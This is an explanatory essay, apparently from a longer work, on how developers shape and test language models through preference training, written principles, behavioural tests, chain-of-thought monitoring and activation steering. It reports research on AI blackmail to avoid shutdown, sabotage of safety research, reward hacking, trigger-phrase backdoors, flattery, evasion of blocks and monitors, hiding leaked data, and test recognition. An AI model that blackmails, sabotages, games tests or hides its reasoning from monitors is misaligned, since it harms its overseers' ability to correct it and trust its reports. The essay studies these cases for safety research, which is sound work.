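The simplest way to teach a model how to behave is supervised fine-tuning on good answers written by people. But such answers take a long time to write, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this ability in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. It would be hard to write a formula for a good backflip, so a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one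 about 900 times, which took less than an hour.

Developers train chatbots in much the same way. The chatbot writes two answers to a request, and a rater chooses between them. A second network, the preference model, learns to give each answer a score r. It predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Answer A points out that the costs exceed the income, and answer B praises the plan. The preference model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, which gives A a 0.31 probability of being chosen. The rater chooses A. The loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the training program adjusts the preference model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores become 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

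In the reinforcement learning that follows, the preference model scores the chatbot's answers in place of the raters. If this training goes too far, the chatbot may end up giving strange answers that the preference model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the chatbot they started with, and maximise the average of

r − β × log(p / p₀)

Here p is the probability the chatbot now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best chatbot under this rule multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If A and B started out equally likely and β is 0.2, their scores of 0.9 and 0.5 make A about 7.4 times as likely as B. Those scores predict that about 60% of raters would prefer A to B, but when the chatbot gives one of the two answers,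 it now gives A about 88% of the time. If raters slightly preferred flattery, training would magnify that preference just as much.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). Raters preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which it released later that year, in a similar way.

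The method rewards whatever the raters approve of, which may not be what the developers want. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding lines to the picture to help raters judge depth. They did not need to study the network, because the problem was what the raters could see.

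### Written principles and tests

Developers can also write down how a model should behave. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to answer harmful requests, criticise its answers using a written principle, and rewrite them. They trained the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers using similar principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness.

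According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI taught Astra, released that September, to understand its written principles by working through many examples of how they apply in real situations. The principles affect the weights only through such examples and the scores that answers receive. Nobody can look up a principle in the finished network to check that the model has adopted it, so developers have to test the model's behaviour.

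Developers test a model both to find faults to train away and to decide whether it is fit for release. These uses can conflict, because a model trained on situations very similar to a test may pass that test without behaving any better elsewhere.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic ran into this conflict after it released Claude 4 in 2025. In one fictional test, a model with access to a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude and models from other companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they looked for training that would prevent this.

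Kutasov and colleagues first looked for the cause of the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. They suspected that in situations its safety training hadn't covered, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

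The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
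| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15 per cent result came from training on roughly 10,000 examples. The AI did the right thing in all of them, so good examples alone achieved little. To get examples with ethical reasons, the researchers had the model write them under extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, and removed those instructions before training.

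In the advice data, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, discussed what to do. In the final step of preparing these conversations, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and rewrote the response to fit it better. When the researchers left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

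In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on ordinary conversations. The model resorted to blackmail in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent without the documents and stories, although the stories weren't written to be about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

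This is some of the best evidence that developers can control a model without studying its mechanisms. The training looked very different from the tests, so the model can't simply have memorised how to pass them. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the tests. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

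Kutasov and colleagues relied on a theory of what the model had learned, based on its training data and behaviour rather than on the model's activations. They don't fully understand why documents work better than conversations with the same information, and say that such gaps limit their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. They also can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful actions.

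It is unclear how far the success extends. Anthropic later had AI agents devise training to correct ten kinds of failure, and warned that its tests were only proxies for real-world misbehaviour. It did not check whether the improvements lasted after extensive training on other tasks. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

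### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people is a simpler case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. People sometimes like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks that this signal, together with other changes that each looked like an improvement, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

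The update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. OpenAI released the update on 25 April. After complaints, it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

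OpenAI found a plausible cause without looking inside the model. The cause was in the reward signals, a part of the training program that the company understood. OpenAI then removed the fault by restoring the old version, which undid the rest of the update too, so it didn't have to find a way to correct the new model.

This failure is hard to blame on the model's opacity. Researchers had been publishing tests for flattery since 2022, and OpenAI could have run one before the release. Its own testers also warned it, but it decided to trust the metrics.

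### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a more puzzling failure in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they call misaligned, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

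For comparison, the researchers trained another model on similar requests answered with secure code, and it did not become misaligned. They trained a third on the same insecure code as the first, but with users saying they needed it for a computer security class, and it hardly ever gave misaligned answers. Since the first and third models learned from identical code, the flaws in it can't have been enough to cause the change, and the assistant's apparent intention seems to have mattered.

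A further experiment trained a model on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 per cent of the time without it. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have concluded that the model was safe.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) mentions that experts surveyed before the result was published found it highly unexpected. Turner and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect occurred even in a model with only half a billion weights.

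It can also happen by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making failing programs appear to pass their tests. The model then began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training with conversations made it behave well in conversations, but not when it acted on its own. Kutasov and colleagues suspected the same gap in Claude 4.

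Researchers have found remedies that involve only training. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model, though the study also traced the misalignment to features inside the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. We would expect this from the comparison with the security class, where the same code did no harm once there was an innocent reason for it.

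Researchers failed to predict emergent misalignment because they didn't understand what a model learns from its training beyond the task itself. Better tests can partly make up for this. Anyone who had asked the first model those eight questions would have noticed that something was wrong. But testers would have had to think of asking a programming assistant about humans and AIs, and for the model with the trigger, they would also have had to guess the phrase.

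### Deciding whether to release a model

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what developers can now learn from testing a model before release. In one test, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and the tested model has to accept the block or find a safer way to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to get around the block in 5 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. When the models met a barrier such as a message denying access in another test, Sol tried to get past it in 64 per cent of cases and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI wrote both tests after it had finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass them.

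OpenAI also took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, Codex, and simulated how each model would have continued them. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged no responses at the most serious level, which means taking part in a wider harmful plan. By the rule of three, Astra's rate at that level would be below about 1 in 18,000, but only if the monitor detected every case and Astra behaved as it would in real use.

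Both conditions are doubtful. In 9.6 per cent of the simulated tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of treating the task as a possible test, up from 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra, found such signs in about half of its samples when the model reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were weak evidence about the model either way. The same doubt had arisen about Claude Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier.

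Another outside test found a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed. When OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby, Sol attacked the shortcut in 55 per cent of cases and Astra in none. But when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated similar exercises with internet access apparently left on by mistake, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by using fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in only 2 of 500 attempts.

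A change in wording cut the rate from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and nobody had to know how the model represents permission. Still, the zero in OpenAI's test had poorly predicted what happened in a rather similar situation. AISI also doesn't know how much it mattered that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated. A more realistic test might settle this, but the model might still suspect a simulation more often than the testers think.

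Bad test results can stop a release. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

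In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work.

OpenAI didn't need to explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive in order to withhold it. Tests work well for deciding to withhold a model, because a single clear failure is good evidence of a fault, whatever its cause. Passing a test is much weaker evidence that a model has no faults.

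### Reading what a model writes down

Developers can learn more from tests by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This is still a black-box method, since the reasoning is part of the output. The reasoning can reveal why a model did something, which may be unclear from its actions. For example, if a model does poor safety research, a monitor that sees only the work can't easily tell sabotage from an honest mistake.

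In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks and often wrote openly that it was going to. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only the model's actions and answers caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

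Developers therefore try to keep written reasoning out of whatever they reward or penalise, but they don't always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed its models' written reasoning (their "chain of thought", or CoT) to the training signal on at least two occasions. Such mistakes make it harder to trust that a model isn't hiding something when its written reasoning looks harmless.

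Even without such mistakes, written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer. In 2025 Anthropic added hints to test questions and checked how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint it had used. The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

Newer models make the problem worse because they need to write out less reasoning. OpenAI compared monitors that could read Astra's reasoning with monitors that saw only its actions. It scored them with a measure that, in its basic form, multiplies the share of misbehaviour a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors did substantially better when they could read the reasoning, but they generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

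OpenAI attributes most of this decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every case. On some health questions, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra justified them on grounds that looked independent of that opinion, much as Claude said it had carried the 1.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but this isn't always reassuring. In a task about secretly leaking confidential figures, Astra was easier to catch because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

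Astra can also do far more than earlier models when OpenAI prevents it from writing any reasoning. AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times as long, measured by the time they take people. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that this ability is growing exponentially across leading models. It notes that such figures show how much reasoning a model could do unseen, and that some models write their reasoning down even when they don't have to. Lindsey, whose team found the same trend in Claude Mythos 5.2, expects that developers may catch fewer problems by reading outputs as models do more of their work without writing it down.

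Better tests can't fully solve this problem. A test for flattery would have caught the fault in GPT-4o because the flattery was in its answers, but no monitor can find evidence in reasoning that a model hasn't written down. OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it will probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to train models to keep their reasoning visible and investigating monitors that read activations.

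## Steering a model from the inside with partial understanding

Researchers can change a model's activations as well as read them. This is called steering, and it alters the model's behaviour while it runs, without further training. Steering is a good test of how much understanding control requires, because researchers have to work on the model's internals but often know very little about the activations they are changing.

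### Adding a vector

To steer a model towards some property, researchers can run it on prompts that have the property and on similar prompts that don't. They record the activations at one layer, average them for each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives the steering vector v:

v = (average with the property) − (average without it)

When the model is in use, they replace its activations h at that layer with

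h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α steers the model away from the property. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the researchers stop adding the vector.

Suppose a model's activations were just three numbers. The first is high in formal text, the second in text about money, and the third in text about cooking. (Real activations have thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning.) To make the model more formal, researchers use two formal prompts: a letter to a bank, with activations (4, 2, 0), and a dinner invitation, with (4, 0, 2). These average (4, 1, 1). Their two casual prompts, a message about pasta with (1, 0, 2) and one about the weekend with (1, 0, 0), average (1, 0, 1). Subtracting the casual average from the formal one gives v = (3, 1, 0).

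The 1 in the middle is there only because one of the formal prompts happened to be about a bank, and it has nothing to do with formality.

The researchers now add v to the activations (1, 0, 2), which the model produces while writing a chatty recipe for soup. Most models rescale their activations before the next layer uses them, so the ratios between the numbers matter more than their overall size. The last column of the table therefore shows each vector rescaled to a length of 1.

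| α | Activations | Rescaled (formal, money, cooking) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 2) | (0.45, 0, 0.89) |
| 1 | (4, 1, 2) | (0.87, 0.22, 0.44) |
| 4 | (13, 4, 2) | (0.95, 0.29, 0.15) |

With α at 1, the recipe becomes formal but is still more about cooking than money. With α at 4, money outweighs cooking, and the model may mention interest rates in the recipe. Using more prompts would reduce this side effect. But even a vector with no money component, (3, 0, 0), would reduce cooking to 0.15 at α = 4, because formality would dominate.

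Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic let the public try for a day in May 2024, is the best-known example of steering a model too hard. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, had used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. They held the feature at a high value whatever the text was about, rather than adding a fixed amount to it. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. When someone asked the public version how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

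The researchers knew what the feature represented and could turn it up without knowing how the later layers used it to produce advice about tolls. But the model was not well controlled, since it brought up the bridge in answer to every question.

### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests

Anthropic has a set of 100 invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct while nobody is logging its actions. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved in none, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, it said in over 80 per cent of its responses that it seemed to be in a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, couldn't rule out that the low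 rates it found were partly due to evaluation awareness.

Anthropic's researchers therefore tried to make the model less suspicious. They collected 14 vectors that might represent its recognition that it was being tested. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Some of these had become more active on such tests during training. The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. For one, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". Another pair contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation.

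They then subtracted one vector at a time from the model's activations, at every token, and ran the scenarios again. All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. The most effective raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8 or 9 per cent, while most of the others left it at zero or raised it to 1 to 5 per cent. In one scenario, a company's AI had been sharing confidential techniques with students and had a chance to delete the files before an inspection. Claude normally refused. With the vector for testing subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

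The researchers also tried two other sets of tests.

| Test | Responses mentioning a test | Misbehaviour | Highest rate after steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The experiment shows that the original misbehaviour rate of zero was weak evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. It doesn't show that the true rate was 8 per cent. That figure is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering to have as much effect as possible without garbling the model's output. The scenarios were also still artificial.

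Evaluation awareness also can't explain the whole improvement. Even the steered model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4, and much better on the sabotage test. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, misbehaved considerably more than the final version when both were steered in the same way. Anthropic concludes that later training made the model better behaved in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests. The better behaviour may not extend far beyond the tests, since Anthropic had trained the model on scenarios resembling some of them.

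The simplest vectors did as well as the more elaborate ones. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, calls the vector from a single pair of prompts the best method, despite the enormous effort researchers had put into sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credits the result to "incredibly stupid methods". The evidence in the system card is more mixed. Anthropic also steered the model during longer conversations in which another AI tried to draw it into bad behaviour, and two vectors stood out for causing several kinds of misconduct. One came from the pair of prompts about fictional and real scenarios, and the other was the feature for fake or suspicious content.

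### Ruling out side effects

The vector for formality in the soup example also contained a component for money. A vector for evaluation awareness might similarly contain a component for whatever makes Claude behave well. Subtracting the vector would then make Claude misbehave even if its behavior had never depended on whether it was being tested. The Google DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check.

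Anthropic's researchers made several such checks. They steered the model with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength as the selected features, and it never misbehaved, so a strong push in an arbitrary direction was not enough to cause misbehavior. They discarded nonsensical responses and pointed out that their pairs of prompts contained nothing about good or bad conduct. On the financial crimes test, where the model seldom mentioned tests to begin with, steering caused no misbehavior, though a vector that simply removed Claude's ethics should have had some effect.

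The check with random features is a fair comparison only for the features, because the researchers scaled all the features to the same length but not the vectors from pairs of prompts.

They also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They took 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned a test, and measured how well the features' activity predicted which of the rest were misaligned. It did so only slightly better than chance. This suggests that silent recognition of tests played some part in the model's good behaviour, but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

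A remaining worry is that the steered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. The researchers suggest that steering may have made it carry out whatever actions were available, or just made it reason less well. These explanations can't be complete, because in another scenario the steered model wrote that using certain data would violate the rules, and then used the data.

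The researchers needed very little understanding of the model to do this. They knew from the model's outputs that it recognised tests, and they guessed that a contrast between two sentences would capture this. Anthropic says that it doesn't yet understand the mechanism, and that the model was not necessarily scheming, since noticing a test might have reminded it of its principles. The Google DeepMind team, which had recently given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, takes the case as evidence that partial understanding is enough to be useful.

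This partial understanding was enough to show that a test result was unreliable, but the researchers would have needed to know more to show that a model is safe. Several vectors stopped Claude from talking about tests without making it misbehave. Claude may then have believed the scenarios were real and behaved well anyway, or it may still have recognised them as tests and stopped saying so. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases, so the researchers would need to know what the vector had removed to tell them apart.

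The problem persists in Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic found that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. So far the effects on its behaviour have been modest.

### Finding a fact and changing it

If understanding a model helps people control it, then knowing where the model stores a fact should help them change that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

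Researchers had been using causal tracing to locate facts in a model. They give the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and scramble the activations for "Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "Paris" back, they conclude that the layer matters for the fact. Hase and colleagues traced many facts this way, then edited the weights of different layers to make the model give a new answer. They found that how well an edit worked depended heavily on which layer they edited, but hardly at all on where they had traced the fact.

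This seems less strange if we compare it to swapping a letter in the mail for a different one. Someone could make the swap at the post box, the sorting office or the front door, and knowing which office handled the original doesn't tell them where the swap would be easiest.

Hase and colleagues did have causal knowledge, since restoring a layer brought the answer back, but it didn't let them predict the effects of a different kind of intervention. A sceptic can say that studying a model's internals failed to help anyone control it. A supporter of interpretability can reply that causal tracing finds a location but doesn't explain how the model recalls a fact, so it falls short of the mechanistic understanding that is supposed to help. Both are right, but the supporter then has to produce an explanation that does help people control the model.

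### Comparing steering with a plain request

People who want a model to write about baseball can just ask it to. Any method that works on activations has to compete with this. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set up a large comparison using two of Google's Gemma models and lists of 500 concepts. The model had to work each concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another model then gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i), and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

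3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any of the three ratings is 0, the overall score is 0, so a fluent answer about a bridge scores 0 if it doesn't address the question.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Only one method that worked on activations came close to prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues had developed that method themselves by training a vector both to detect a concept and to produce it.

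They also tested how well each method could detect whether a text contained a concept. The difference between two averages, the same v as in our soup example, was among the best methods for this, although it steered the model less effectively than prompting did. So a direction that detects a concept well may not be a good way to make the model use it.

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Understanding and Control*, a summary by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, they put four methods of reading activations into a common form. Each method translates activations into features that people can understand and edit, then translates the edited features back into activations. Bhalla and colleagues measured how often an edit had the intended effect and how much it reduced the text's coherence. The two simplest methods, which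 read activations as if they were about to become output tokens, had the highest success rates. Probes and sparse autoencoders were less reliable, and prompting worked better than any of the edits.

Bhalla and colleagues also propose judging interpretability methods by whether people can use them to change a model's behaviour. This is a sensible guard against explanations that merely sound good, but it can't be the only test of understanding. People could dramatically change Golden Gate Claude's behaviour without being able to explain how it wrote a sentence.

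These comparisons are somewhat unfair to steering, because developers train models to follow written instructions, so prompting should do well at any task people can state as a request. Prompting is much less promising when the model has a reason not to believe what it reads. Anthropic could have told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the scenarios were not tests, but a suspicious model might well take that as a sign that they were.

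### Why the right label matters

Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) suspected that sparse autoencoders had done badly in AxBench partly because researchers had steered with the wrong features. Researchers had chosen features by their labels, which language models had inferred from texts that activated each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which users had tagged with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active on most posts with that tag and on few others. They kept only features that also seemed able to influence the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

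With these changes, sparse autoencoders performed nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though still worse than prompting. So some of the features useful for steering were already in the model but had misleading names. Knowing better what the features meant improved control, and in this case that knowledge came from people's labels for ordinary text.

Even an accurate label for a feature may not be enough to predict what suppressing it will do. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to mean "green". Both were active on the same word and made words for green more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other did nothing.

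The researchers found out why by looking at which later features each one influenced. The first influenced features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The second influenced features for the codes that web designers use for colours. This suggested that the second feature would matter when someone asks for the code for green, and suppressing it did change the model's answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

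The researchers used a feature's connections to predict when changing it would work, the sort of prediction that Hase and colleagues couldn't get from causal tracing. But the method is not yet dependable. In ten groups of similar-looking features, the researchers had another Claude model rank the features by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is the average for guessing, the model scored 0.45 when it saw the usual descriptions and 0.36 when it also saw the connections.

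### When Claude picks the wrong answer

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got every one right. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. It often chose the wrong option instead of openly declining to answer.

The model scored 48.1 per cent, about what it would get by tossing a coin. Someone watching only the output might think it was deliberately misleading a dangerous user, but a model that always did this would score near zero.

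Goel and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that the statement changed which answer the model took to be correct. They ruled this out for most questions, because a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in 93 per cent of cases. The second was that the model selected the right answer and swapped it at the last moment. They ruled this out by looking at attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention component. Certain heads normally pick out the option that carries the "correct answer" feature. After a harmful statement, these heads often attended to the wrong option, so the error began before any last-moment swap.

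The remaining explanation was that something interfered with the heads. Goel and colleagues found a feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers a harmless alternative. When this feature interacted with others that mark harmful phrases, it reduced the heads' attention to those phrases. The two options then received similar attention, and the wrong one often received slightly more. Suppressing this feature alone brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Suppressing it only where it acted on some of the heads in the middle layers worked just as well, as the explanation implies.

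Goel and colleagues knew much more than one cause. They could describe the steps between the user's statement and the wrong answer, and they used that description to search for other features that interact with the same heads in a similar way. They found one for lists of medical symptoms that helps explain why the model tells people who ask for a diagnosis to see a doctor.

The explanation still has gaps. Making the wrong option seem more harmful raised the model's accuracy to 81 per cent. Making the right option seem less harmful should also have restored accuracy, but didn't do so consistently. Some of the interference came from parts of the activations that the features don't capture. The researchers also don't know which training caused the habit, which the model didn't have before fine-tuning. They restored accuracy to test their explanation, not to improve the model. A developer would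 presumably want the model to refuse a dangerous request openly instead of giving either answer.

### Features behind a bad character

In a 2025 study of persona features, OpenAI researchers looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o when training on insecure code made it broadly misaligned. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training, listed the features that had become more active, and steered the model with those features to see which affected the misbehaviour.

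The most important feature was one they called the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

This suggests why training on bad code could lead a model to talk of enslaving humans. GPT-4o had already learned from its training data what villains are like. Strengthening that general character is one way to make a model write harmful code, and it affects everything else the model says. This explanation also fits the result for the security class, since a helpful teacher might write insecure code too.

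OpenAI could repair the models without this explanation, but the feature was useful as a warning. In some models trained on data containing a small share of bad examples, the feature was already more active even though tests still found no misalignment.

Sometimes changing the data isn't an option. Google DeepMind describes a project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang on training data in which every example has a misleading property. They identified directions for the unwanted concepts and removed those directions from the activations during training, so that the model couldn't rely on the concepts. This prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data. The researchers had to know which concepts to remove, but not how the model would have used them.

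OpenAI was not looking specifically for villains. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders work best in this kind of search, when researchers don't know what they are looking for. When they do know, as with evaluation awareness, he finds simple steering vectors and probes work better.

### Steering with single neurons

Researchers turned to features because single neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons are easier to understand if we look at what they contribute as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two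 unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

A neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. This is the same operation as h + αv, except that the model computes α from the text. Researchers can therefore steer with a neuron's vector without collecting contrasting prompts or training a sparse autoencoder.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons according to what activates them and what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as methods that need training. They generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The researchers had to know what individual neurons do, but not how thousands of them work together.

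Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. Developers couldn't have discovered this from test scores alone, because a model scores worse on questions about hacking in either case.

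## Whether the required understanding can be had

Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to recognise that it was being tested, without knowing how it did so. They would probably need to know much more about a model to guarantee that it will never do something, and some researchers doubt that anyone can know that much.

If developers need a full account of a powerful model's mechanisms to control it reliably, and nobody can produce one, then nobody can control such a model reliably. The argument for understanding models then becomes an argument for not building them. Yudkowsky and Soares already conclude that powerful models shouldn't be built, because no mature theory of intelligence exists. If an adequate account were impossible, waiting for one wouldn't help. Avoiding their conclusion requires showing either that people can produce a full account or that they can control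 models without one.

### Fitting a terabyte into a paragraph

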